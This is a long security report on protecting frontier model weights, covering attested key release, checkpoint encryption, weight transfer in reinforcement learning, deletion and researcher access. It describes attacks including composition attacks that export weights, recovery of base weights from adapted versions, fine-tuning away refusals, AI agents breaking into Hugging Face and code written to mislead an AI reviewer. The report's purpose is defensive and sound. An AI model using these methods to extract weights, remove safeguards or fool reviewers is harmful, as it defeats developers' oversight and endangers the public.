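These GPUs rely on the CPU beside them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the technology as extending a protected area from the CPU to the GPU. A driver in the CPU's TEE agrees on a secret key with the GPU and encrypts the data it sends. If an attacker breaks the CPU's protection, they can read the weights before the driver sends them. Thiergart and colleagues cite this dependence as a gap in Blackwell. They want accelerators that control access to their own memory even if the CPU is compromised, and they point to a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC as evidence that this is possible. They also warn that new hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories have to press chip companies for them early.

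Physical attacks are a more immediate weakness. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. NVIDIA excludes only some of them, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, who list "basic" attacks as covered and "sophisticated" ones as not covered. Their examples of basic attacks include devices placed on the connections between a processor and its memory.

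Later in 2025, academic researchers showed that such devices could defeat the CPU protection that NVIDIA's GPUs depend on. In an attack called TEE.fail, they used inexpensive equipment to record encrypted traffic between processor and memory, and recovered secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems, including some that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Two similar attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks before. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their products' protection.

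A stolen signing key is especially harmful to attested key release because the thief could sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one, and the key service would send that computer real keys. The laboratory can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from chips it has installed and recorded, and only over its own network. Someone who tampers with one of those machines could still obtain keys, so the Confidential Computing Consortium treats the security of the building as part of the design. A laboratory that rents machines must therefore still trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, although the hardware is supposed to remove the need to trust its administrators.

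Outsiders also struggle to check how well the GPUs protect data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent study of NVIDIA's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. The researchers reconstructed the design, tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between CPU and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A laboratory that adopts the system must place considerable trust in NVIDIA's engineering.

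Even flawless isolation might not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which someone combines approved operations to get data out. For example, the accelerator has to allow matrix multiplication, because a model multiplies its weights by numbers computed from the input, and it has to allow the export of results. But multiplying a weight matrix by the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, produces the weight matrix itself. An attacker who controls the host computer and can choose both operations could therefore export the weights as if they were an ordinary result.

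Checking each operation separately can't catch this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC. Or engineers could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no sequence of these leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators lack such protection, and they don't settle whether either remedy is practical for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings. Research code would probably be the hardest case, because researchers keep trying new sequences of operations.

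### The cheaper alternative: encryption with access lists

Most organisations encrypt files in storage and keep a list of accounts that may open them. The storage service decrypts a file for any account on the list. Cloud companies include this in their ordinary services, and researchers can use their normal tools. However, as NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes, the data is still exposed in memory while a program uses it. Anyone with a listed account can also save an unencrypted copy anywhere they have write access.

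The table compares access lists with attested key release, assuming that the laboratory also encrypts all outputs by default.

| Attacker | Encryption with access lists | Attested release with encrypted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk or backup | Stops them if the keys are elsewhere | Stops them if the keys are elsewhere |
| Outsider using a researcher's account | Doesn't stop them | Stops them from copying readable weights, but they can still run approved jobs |
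| Server or cloud administrator who reads memory | Doesn't stop them | Stops them unless the TEE has a flaw |
| Employee who copies a checkpoint | Doesn't stop them if they are on the list | Gives them only an encrypted copy |
| Person who can edit the key policy alone | Doesn't stop them | Doesn't stop them; the laboratory must require a second approver |
| Attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program | Doesn't stop them | May not stop them, though output encryption limits what they can send out |
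| Intruder with physical access and special equipment | Doesn't stop them | Doesn't stop them reliably |

Access lists fit RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop outside hackers making a moderate effort. They do little against the employees and industrial spies whom SL3 also covers, unless the laboratory keeps the list very short. Attested release is most useful against employees, people who have taken over their accounts, and administrators of rented machines. Neither method would be enough by itself against a state's top-priority operation, which could recruit a programmer, tamper with a server and look for unknown flaws at the same time.

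Attested release may slow inference only slightly. NVIDIA reports from its own tests that its protected GPUs keep up to 98 percent of their normal performance, though the effect on training may differ. The added engineering work is probably a bigger burden. Someone has to package each program, review it, record its fingerprint and update the policy whenever it changes. A laboratory with ten stable conversion and serving programs could manage that fairly easily, but one with hundreds of experimental scripts would struggle.

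Laboratories also need to check which people a product is meant to keep out. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 so that frontier developers could run sensitive work on dedicated servers belonging to other companies. NVIDIA says the laboratory operates and verifies the servers itself, so it does not need to trust the company that owns them. This could protect a checkpoint from that company, but it would not by itself keep out the laboratory's own administrators.

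## Protecting checkpoints while a model is being trained

A training run may save its state every hour, and each save passes through several kinds of memory and storage before it reaches final storage. If engineers encrypt only the final file, the copies made along the way remain readable. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, machines also send each other complete sets of weights every few minutes, often without creating a file.

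### The path of a checkpoint

Suppose the laboratory trains the invented 1-trillion-parameter model on 4,000 GPUs, in 500 servers of eight. No single GPU can hold the model, so the training software divides the weights and the optimizer's numbers into parts, called shards, and spreads them across the GPUs. If the software splits the 14 TB training state evenly, each GPU saves a 3.5 GB shard and each server saves 28 GB in total.

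Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses for this. It has saved a 405-billion-parameter model from 8,960 GPUs. A save goes roughly as follows:

1. Each GPU copies its shard into a reserved area of the server's main memory. The rest of the save runs in the background while training continues.
2. Processes on the server turn the copied numbers into files and put them in a folder held in memory. Many other systems use a local disk here.
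3. Other processes upload the files to shared storage. Each GPU contributes one file of weights, one of optimizer numbers and one of smaller items, such as the state of the random-number generator.
4. A single index file in the same storage records which part of the model each piece belongs to and where to find it.

The table shows who could read the data at each point if the laboratory used ordinary servers and no encryption.

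| Where the data is | What is readable there | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | The GPU's own shard, and other weights as they pass through | Anyone who controls the server's operating system |
| Main memory | The server's 28 GB | The same people, and the cloud company if the server is rented |
| Staging folder or local disk | The same 28 GB, as ordinary files | Any program with permission to open the folder, and anyone who removes the disk for repair |
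| Network to storage | Every shard in turn | Anyone who controls the network equipment |
| Shared storage | All 14 TB and the index | Storage administrators and every account with read permission |

Shared storage is the easiest place to steal the whole model, because it holds all the shards and the instructions for assembling them. A single server's staging folder is much less useful. Wan and colleagues found that the plan assigning pieces to GPUs stays the same throughout a training session, so an intruder who copied the folder after every save would only get newer versions of the same 28 GB. An intruder who could read the memory of that server's GPUs might get the complete model, because in fully sharded training, a common method, each GPU collects the weights of every layer in turn.

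### What pruning changes

Saving 14 TB every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 training states totaling 30,240 TB, or about 30 petabytes (PB). A large company can afford to store that much. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's storage has a capacity of hundreds of PB and that all checkpoint files have to be kept "for traceability".

If the laboratory instead keeps every save from the last 24 hours and one from each earlier day, it ends the run with 24 + 89 = 113 states, which take up about 1.6 PB. Removing the optimizer's numbers from the 89 older states would reduce each to 2 TB and the total to about 0.5 PB.

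Pruning removes 95 percent of the copies but much less of the risk, since a thief needs only one late checkpoint. If all the copies sit in one folder with one list of readers, someone who can open one can open them all. Pruning helps more when some copies are on older storage, under an outdated key policy or in backups that nobody checks. It also leaves staff with an inventory short enough to review. Late checkpoints matter most to a thief, so the laboratory should prune them at least as strictly as early ones.

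### Encrypting on the host or on the accelerator

The laboratory has to encrypt each shard before it reaches the staging folder, either in the CPU's TEE or on the GPU itself.

With host encryption, the GPU sends its shard over an encrypted link to the CPU's protected memory, and a small component there encrypts it again with the checkpoint's key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one core of the tested server's processor could encrypt nearly 14 GB per second. At that rate, one core should encrypt a server's 28 GB in about two seconds. However, the shards are briefly readable in the CPU's protected memory, where an attacker with physical access and equipment like that used in TEE.fail might get them.

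With accelerator encryption, the GPU encrypts the shard with the checkpoint's key before sending it out, and the server only moves it. This is close to what the SL5 draft calls for but harder to build. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that a GPU can run the encryption half of AES-GCM in parallel, but that the tampering check is serial. Engineers have to split the data into chunks and check each separately. The GPU would also need to hold the checkpoint's key and arrange the data into its final format, work the CPU does now. Host encryption inside a TEE is therefore the more practical choice today.

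### One key for the run or one for each checkpoint

A single key for the whole run is simple to manage, but anyone who steals it can open all 2,160 saves, and destroying it to delete one save would delete the rest too.

Using only one key also makes a program more likely to break AES-GCM's rule against reusing piece numbers. Suppose a run fails just after saving at step 10,500 and resumes from step 10,000. When it reaches step 10,500 again, it saves slightly different weights. If the software derives piece numbers from the step and the GPU, it reuses the earlier numbers. An attacker who kept both versions can then learn how they differ and may be able to forge other pieces.

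Using a fresh random key for every attempted save avoids this. Each save has 12,000 GPU files, and the full run has about 26 million, so the key service shouldn't have to issue a key for each file. It can issue one checkpoint key per save, from which the encrypting component derives the file keys.

Separate keys don't protect against losing the master key that wraps them. If a run as expensive as GPT-4's lost every checkpoint when it was 95 percent complete, about $74 million of work would be lost. But while the GPUs are running, they hold the current state in memory, and engineers can save it again under a new key. The run is lost only if training also stops before they do so. A fire or power failure could both stop training and cause the loss of the master key if the key service is in the same building.

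The laboratory can guard against this by keeping the master key in hardware security modules at two sites. The training software should count a save as complete only when both sites have stored the checkpoint's wrapped key. A separate job should then reopen the checkpoint with a newly requested key, and the laboratory should keep the previous checkpoint until that test succeeds. If the key service is unavailable, the software must not write unencrypted files. To prepare for outages, it can request keys for the next few saves in advance and hold them in protected memory.

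### Restarting on different machines

After a failure, the run often resumes on a different set of GPUs. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases in which pretraining resumed with the model divided differently, for example because engineers had removed faulty machines. If eight GPUs saved a model and six load it, some of the six need parts of more than one file. The component should therefore encrypt each file in small pieces, so that a GPU can decrypt only the parts it needs.

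Some TEEs can seal data, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same chip can reproduce. If a server breaks down, its sealed checkpoint shards can't be read when they are needed to resume training. Checkpoint keys should therefore depend on the approved program and the run, and the list of machines allowed to use them should already include the spares. If staff have to register replacements during an outage, they will be tempted to skip the checks.

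Engineers may also restart a run after fixing a bug, and the key service will reject the corrected program until someone approves it. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 4,000 idle GPUs cost $12,000 an hour. That cost puts pressure on the reviewer, but it also makes keeping two reviewers on call cheap compared with the delay. An emergency rule that lets one engineer approve a program alone would give an insider a reason to cause an emergency.

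### Read access for evaluation jobs

Evaluation jobs, which test how well the model is learning, probably open checkpoints far more often than restarts do. Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 cases where a checkpoint was re-split for evaluation, more than ten times the number for resumed pretraining. They counted another 13,080 for moves between training stages, such as from pretraining to fine-tuning.

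ByteDance previously handled these cases with separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, split it differently and uploaded the result. Each job left behind another copy, which suited only one arrangement of GPUs. ByteCheckpoint re-splits the data as it loads, so it needs no new file. For a laboratory that can use such software, this has a security benefit as well as a practical one, because there are fewer copies to protect.

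The simplest policy is to give evaluation programs the same key as the training program. But an evaluation needs only the weights, so the laboratory can use a different key for the optimizer's files. Someone who took over an evaluation job would then be unable to resume the run properly, though they could still steal a working model. A time limit on access would help more. Wan and colleagues observed that evaluation jobs usually download a checkpoint soon after it is created and that access then drops sharply. Permission could expire after two days, and a researcher who wanted an older checkpoint would have to request it.

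Evaluation code changes often and may include test programs from outside the laboratory, so reviewing all of it is impractical. It is better to approve one stable program that loads the checkpoint in a TEE and answers questions. The test code runs elsewhere and receives only the answers. This doesn't work for tests that examine the weights themselves.

### Weight transfer in reinforcement learning

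In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training machines adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Separate GPUs, here called generators, often produce the answers, and they need the new weights after each adjustment.

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteDance's system for sending these updates. At full scale, it sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs at intervals of a few minutes to a few tens of minutes. Generating answers can take more than 90 percent of the training time, so developers add generators to speed it up. Each group of generators holds another complete copy of the model.

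TensorHub normally keeps no separate stored copy of the weights. A central server records which GPUs hold each version. A generator that needs the latest version looks up its location on the server and reads it directly from another GPU's memory. It can then supply that version to other generators. If the last copy of a needed version is about to disappear, the system moves it to a machine's main memory. When generators are in another data centre, the first one fetches the weights over a slower connection, sometimes through a temporary copy in main memory, and passes them to the other generators there.

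Encrypting shared storage does not protect this traffic. Unless each machine uses a TEE and encrypts what it sends, the weights are readable in the generators' memory, on the network and in any temporary copy. The data may also be easy for a thief to use. The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) sends about 260 GB to 24 GPUs after every training step. Before sending, it restores the names and layout of the model's ordinary checkpoint format, so someone who recorded the traffic would have little to convert.

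The laboratory can require attestation before a generator joins. In a system like TensorHub, the central server is a natural place for the check, but the weights don't pass through that server, so the GPUs holding them must also refuse requests from machines it hasn't approved. Some of ByteDance's generators run on spare machines that the cluster may take back at any moment. Each machine would need attestation whenever it joined, and would have to clear its memory on leaving, before anyone else used it. Old versions of the weights don't accumulate, because they are overwritten within a few updates, so one inventory entry for the run can cover them.

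Encrypted transfer is slower with current hardware. The software library described in *fabric-lib* (2025) updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds by writing from 256 training GPUs directly into the memory of 128 others. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and a GPU, so data must pass through the CPU at both ends. They measured the encrypted link between CPU and GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another. If 16 GPUs together held a 16-bit copy of the invented model, each would have to receive 125 GB, which would take about 13 seconds at the higher speed and 36 at the lower. With updates every ten minutes, the transfer would take 2 to 6 percent of the time. With updates every minute, it would take about 20 to 60 percent, and the system would lose that time unless it could keep working during the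 transfer.

### What protected training costs

Most published measurements of how much confidential computing slows AI workloads cover inference. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference on NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 GPU. Confidential computing slows training more because the GPUs exchange far more data.

Asad and Grunseid ran each training job twice on the same server with eight B200s and Intel processors, once with the protection on and once with it off. Using 16-bit numbers, a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per training step with the protection on and 13.95 seconds with it off. The slowdown was larger with 8-bit numbers. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs, and found no effect on the calculations themselves.

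Lee and colleagues had earlier reported much worse results. NVIDIA hadn't released the software needed to train on several protected GPUs in one virtual machine, so the team wrote encryption programs to imitate it and checked them against one real protected H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. In the main tests, every GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs passed their proposed weight changes around a ring. With n GPUs, each exchange required 4 × (n − 1) encryption or decryption operations per GPU. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, needed 142 exchanges per training step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per step. Combining the exchanges into larger batches removed most of the slowdown.

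| Test | Hardware | Time compared with unprotected running |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 1.13 times |
| Training, same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 1.24 times |
| Training, mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 1.11 times |
| Training GPT-2 XL, default settings (Lee and colleagues) | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 41.6 times |
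| Training GPT-2 XL, larger batches | 4 GPUs, imitated encryption | 3.03 times |
| Training GPT-2 XL, fully sharded | 2 GPUs, imitated encryption | 1.21 times |

The B200 results are the better guide to current hardware because they come from the real protection. The imitation ran as ordinary programs on the GPU, whereas Blackwell's link encryption slows group exchanges by a fairly constant amount, about 10 percent. The GPT-2 XL run also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation to offset the communication. But the imitation shows how badly training can slow down when software sends many small encrypted messages.

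If a $78 million run took 10 to 13 percent longer and all its costs rose in proportion, protection would add about $8 million to $10 million. Protection might well cost more on a frontier run, because protected traffic between servers has to take a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid tested one server and did not measure that traffic. Eight GPUs at 10 GB per second could send at most 80 GB per second through the CPUs, while *FlashNext-RL* measured about 390 GB per second between two servers without that detour. A coming standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs exchange protected data directly, but the hardware and software that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Without measurements across many servers, nobody can say with confidence what a fully protected frontier run would cost.

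Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, and the low overhead figure for inference may not apply to generators. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested inference on one H100 while repeatedly swapping models in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, mainly because the protected system had to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. Generators that receive new weights every few minutes face a similar delay, though less often.

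### Training spread over several sites

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators in a weight enclave to encrypt everything they send each other, even between neighbouring chips. It also confines each enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above an enclave's egress limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of drives.

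They acknowledge that training across several sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. As a speculative alternative, they mention reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange proposed weight changes once a day by physical delivery. In a system that updates every ten minutes, the model would go through 144 versions between deliveries.

A network connection to a second site would defeat the purpose of the egress limit. Sending 2 TB of weights every ten minutes takes about 3.3 GB per second on average, and at that speed a thief could copy 0.5 TB in two and a half minutes. Encrypting the connection protects the weights in transit, but it doesn't stop a compromised machine inside the enclave from using the connection. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against a state, and ask for evidence.

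A laboratory that wants SL5 protection would therefore need one site large enough for the whole training run and its generators. It has to decide this years ahead, when it plans its buildings and power supply. A laboratory that already trains across several sites could encrypt the links and accept weaker protection, or redesign its training so that sites rarely exchange weights.

### Deleting checkpoints and keeping them

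Destroying a checkpoint's key is the quickest way to delete 14 TB scattered across thousands of files. The American standards agency NIST calls this cryptographic erase. Before recording a deletion, staff should check that:

- no backup of the key service still contains the key;
- no running job still holds the key or the decrypted weights;
- no job has saved the same weights under another key, as a re-splitting job would;
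- no backup program has copied an unencrypted staging folder.

Forgotten copies cause the most trouble with the last two items, because destroying the original key doesn't affect them. The inventory's parent links should reveal the re-split copies, and excluding staging folders from backup prevents the backup copies.

Quick deletion is also dangerous, since an attacker or a careless administrator could destroy a run by deleting its keys. Amazon's key service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a master key. A laboratory could use a similar delay for checkpoint keys and block all reading of the checkpoints in the meantime.

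Some checkpoints have lasting value for research, but researchers rarely need every save. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family, with the early ones closer together because models change fastest then. An auditor may want to repeat a safety test on the exact version the laboratory tested, which is a reason to keep those versions but not the hourly saves between them.

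Lawsuits can override the deletion schedule. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence (a legal hold). A checkpoint might be relevant to a copyright case, for example if it showed whether the model had memorised a book. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That order didn't concern weights, but destroying a checkpoint's key during a hold could amount to destroying evidence. The key service therefore needs a way to block deletion. A hold doesn't require anyone to keep using the file, so the laboratory can withdraw every program's permission to open it and require two people to restore access.

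Promises to preserve retired models last much longer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models and models in significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment covers finished models, so Anthropic can still delete the training states that led to them. But it means some weights will need protection for decades, long after the people who trained them have left and the original hardware has stopped working.

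An archive of this kind should have its own master key, kept offline and divided so that several people must cooperate to use it. ByteDance's system is less suitable because it moves old files to cheaper disks but keeps their original access paths for convenience. Unless someone changes the permissions, everyone who could open a checkpoint when it was new can still open it years later. Staff can check that archived files are intact by comparing fingerprints of the encrypted data, without decrypting the weights, and can test the master key on a small harmless file. If the laboratory closes or changes owners, whoever controls the key controls every model in the archive, so the laboratory should decide in advance who may inherit the key and when someone must destroy it.

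## Fine-tuned variants and researchers' access to weights

People open fine-tuned models far more often than old checkpoints, so limits on who may read them affect research every day.

A full fine-tune, in which training can change every weight, is a complete model of the same size as its parent. It keeps most of the parent's ability, so a thief who has it doesn't need the parent. Its training to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection after a theft, because the thief can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss-120b when the company was preparing to publish its weights. They used further reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests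 such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, held up. A laboratory should therefore protect a full fine-tune at least as strongly as its parent, and more strongly if the extra training taught it a dangerous skill.

### What an adapter gives away

An adapter looks like an exception because it is a small file that does nothing by itself. The widely used kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), changes a weight matrix W as follows:

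W' = W + BA

W' is the changed matrix, and B and A are the two thin matrices described earlier. If the adapter has rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. At higher ranks, BA is a sum of several such rank-1 matrices.

For an input x, the layer computes W'x = Wx + BAx. The first term reflects nearly everything the model learned in pretraining, and the second adds a correction. A thief with only B and A can compute the corrections but has nothing to apply them to. Adding them to an unrelated model would probably just damage it, even if the dimensions matched.

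The dimensions of B and A still show how wide the model's layers are, and the list of matrices usually shows how many layers it has. Engineers often add BA to W before they put a model into service, because the merged model runs as fast as the original, and they may keep the adapter as a separate file. Someone who steals the public service's merged weights, W′, and a 4 GB adapter set can then recover the base model, apart from small rounding errors, by calculating W = W′ − BA. This is another reason to give an adapter the same label as its base model.

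### Recovering the base model from several versions

A thief may not need the adapter files at all. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered base weights from several merged versions of the same model. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, works because the versions share the same W and differ only by low-rank matrices. It handles each weight matrix separately:

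1. Average the versions and use the result as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each version, which leaves that version's BA plus an error.
3. Replace each remainder with the closest matrix of the adapter's rank. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds it directly.
4. Subtract these matrices from their versions and average the results to get a better guess at W.
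5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker doesn't need training data and never has to run the model. Horwitz and colleagues say a cluster of desktop GPUs can recover the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in under five minutes. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error was for the recovered weights than for those of an ordinary fine-tuned version, averaged over the layers on a logarithmic scale.

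| Original model | Versions used | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | 5 | About 200 billion times |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | About 80 billion times |
| Mistral-7B, versions trained to follow instructions | 12 | About 70 million times |
| Mistral-7B, versions trained on preferences between answers | 8 | About 1 trillion times |

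The Stable Diffusion versions came from a public website where users share adapters, so the method isn't limited to versions that researchers prepared for the test.

With a single version, the attacker can't separate the original weights W from the adapter BA, because infinitely many pairs add up to the same W'. Two versions reveal the difference between their adapters, but many pairs of adapters would give that difference. A third version narrows the choice, because any pattern that appears both in the difference between versions 1 and 2 and in the difference between versions 1 and 3 probably comes from adapter 1. In exact arithmetic, three versions should be enough if their adapters change unrelated parts of the matrix. Horwitz and colleagues needed more in practice, but they expect later methods to need fewer. Releasing four versions may therefore be unsafe, even though the experiments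 used five.

Horwitz and colleagues did not test full fine-tunes, which they call probably the hardest case. The thief must already have several complete models, and the retraining that Wallace and colleagues describe would remove the refusals from any one of them. Recovering the base model therefore matters most when a developer publishes adapted versions but withholds the base model, or installs a different version at each customer's site. A thief could combine copies from several customers, so the developer should count all versions of one base model together. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, and a developer cannot recall weights it has published.

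The same arithmetic can help security staff identify a file. The difference between two models' matrices has low rank if the models differ only by adapters, and normally has full rank if they come from different base models. Horwitz and colleagues used this test to spot a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among versions of 1.5. Staff who find unlisted weights could run the same test against known models to fill in the inventory's parent field.

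### Variants more dangerous than the product

Testers fine-tune some models to find out the worst they could do. Wallace and colleagues trained two such versions of gpt-oss. They trained one for biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and the other for cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. On OpenAI's own tests taken together, both versions performed below o3, a stronger OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields.

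On one biology test with long written answers, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned for biology did better than human experts. Judged only by its zero, gpt-oss would have fallen below any capability threshold.

This study used at least five models without normal refusals: a helpful-only gpt-oss, the biology and cybersecurity versions, a helpful-only o3, and a version of the smaller o4-mini that the researchers had trained not to refuse. OpenAI published the parent of the biology and cybersecurity versions, but its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the versions themselves as internal models that the company is not releasing. The lineage rule misses such models, so a worst-case variant needs its own label.

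Someone who stole a finished variant would also need neither the money nor the expertise to train one. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on GPU time and the skill to use it. They note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. When testing ends, the laboratory can delete the variant and keep the scores, training data and settings. It then has one fewer dangerous model to guard, and can repeat the training at a known cost if an auditor asks. The data and settings need protection too, and Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of theirs.

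In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two models, and AI agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, had "reduced cyber refusals". It also ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in the public service. Refusals come largely from a model's weights, but classifiers are separate programs, so a thief who steals even the ordinary product's weights does not get its classifiers.

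The incident tested how quickly a laboratory could find and lock every copy of a dangerous model, although it was not a theft of weights. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had shut down the workloads using the prototype's family and locked down the weights by 23 July. Two days later they stopped training and inference for models derived from the prototype. On 29 July they shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. They also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from the original research locations and began changing the keys. An inventory with reliable parent links would let staff find a whole family in one search, rather than discover its last member six days later.

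### Labels that follow the weights

Product names are a poor guide to which files need protection. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. In the system card, a safety document released with the model, Anthropic said that Fable has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". The two differ in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes two configurations of one model.

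Suppose a laboratory in this position gave its restricted product a strict label and its public product an ordinary one. A thief could get the restricted model by taking the weights from the public service and running them without the rerouting. The public service probably also runs on more machines, so the weaker label would apply to more copies.

One name can also cover several models, so people can mistake one for another. For example, the GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tested in July had fewer safeguards than the GPT-5.6 Sol it sold. The label should therefore depend on the file's fingerprint and parent. The inventory can list product names in a separate field, along with the safeguards that each service adds.

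### Access to a model without its weights

Two leaked xAI access keys show why an inventory should also record who can send requests to each model. In May 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had published a working key in code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked keys, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. Some were unreleased versions of Grok, and others appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The key still worked when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team at the end of April, nearly two months after warning the employee. In July 2025, Krebs reported that a US government employee had published another key, which gave access to at least 52 xAI models.

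These keys let their holders send prompts and receive answers, but did not give access to the weights. Someone with such a key could use an unreleased model, try to extract private training data from it, or collect its answers to train a distilled model. xAI could end all of that by cancelling the key, but a thief with the weights can run the model indefinitely, retrain it and avoid the developer's monitoring.

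With a helpful-only model, however, an attacker may get most of what they want just by using it, without stealing its weights. A single session could produce dangerous instructions that are unavailable from the public product. Testers' keys to such models should expire within hours and work only from approved machines.

The Indian Express reported that researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in July 2026, using an Anthropic model to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says it does not keep model weights there, but the code could still help an attacker find them, for example by showing which programs read the weights and where those programs look.

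### Four ways to let researchers work on protected models

Researchers usually debug a model in small steps. They run a few lines of code, look at the numbers inside a layer and decide what to try next. They often work in a notebook, which keeps the model loaded in memory between steps. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues places fine-tuning and research on a model's inner workings inside weight enclaves, where it bans interactive coding and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs.

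A laboratory can choose among at least four forms of access.

| Form of access | Who can still read the weights | Research that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Open notebook | Every researcher with a session, and anyone who takes over their account | Little or none |
| Submitted jobs with reviewed outputs | The approved program, and anyone who can get a malicious program past review | Debugging and exploration in many small steps |
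| Fixed set of approved queries | The query program and the people who maintain it | Methods that nobody planned for |
| Free work on smaller stand-in models | No researcher; only the systems that run the large model | Study of behaviour that appears only in the large model |

**Open notebooks.** A TEE does little to stop a researcher with an open notebook from copying weights, because the researcher's code runs inside the protected memory. The laboratory can put the notebook on an isolated network and send only a picture of the screen to the researcher's desk, but someone could still film the screen. If the notebook displayed data as large QR codes, which hold about 3 KB each, ten codes per second would transfer about 30 KB per second. At that rate, copying 0.5 TB would take more than six months of continuous filming, but copying a 4 GB adapter set would take less than two days. Denser patterns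 would be faster. A screen-only notebook is therefore a reasonable barrier to copying large models but a weak one for small files.

With submitted jobs, the researcher writes a program, a second person reviews it, and the laboratory runs it on the protected model. The release program described earlier checks the output. The main drawback is delay. Suppose a debugging problem takes 40 steps. A researcher who spends five minutes on each step in an interactive notebook finishes in 3 hours and 20 minutes. If each step is a submission that takes an hour to return, the same work takes 40 hours. Submitting four possible next steps together might reduce that to 10 hours, if the researcher guesses well.

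Review also takes staff. If 100 researchers each submit four programs a day and each review takes 15 minutes, the laboratory needs 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers. It can reduce this work by approving some programs once and then letting researchers change only a few listed settings. An AI reviewer could take over more of the work, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to mislead such a reviewer.

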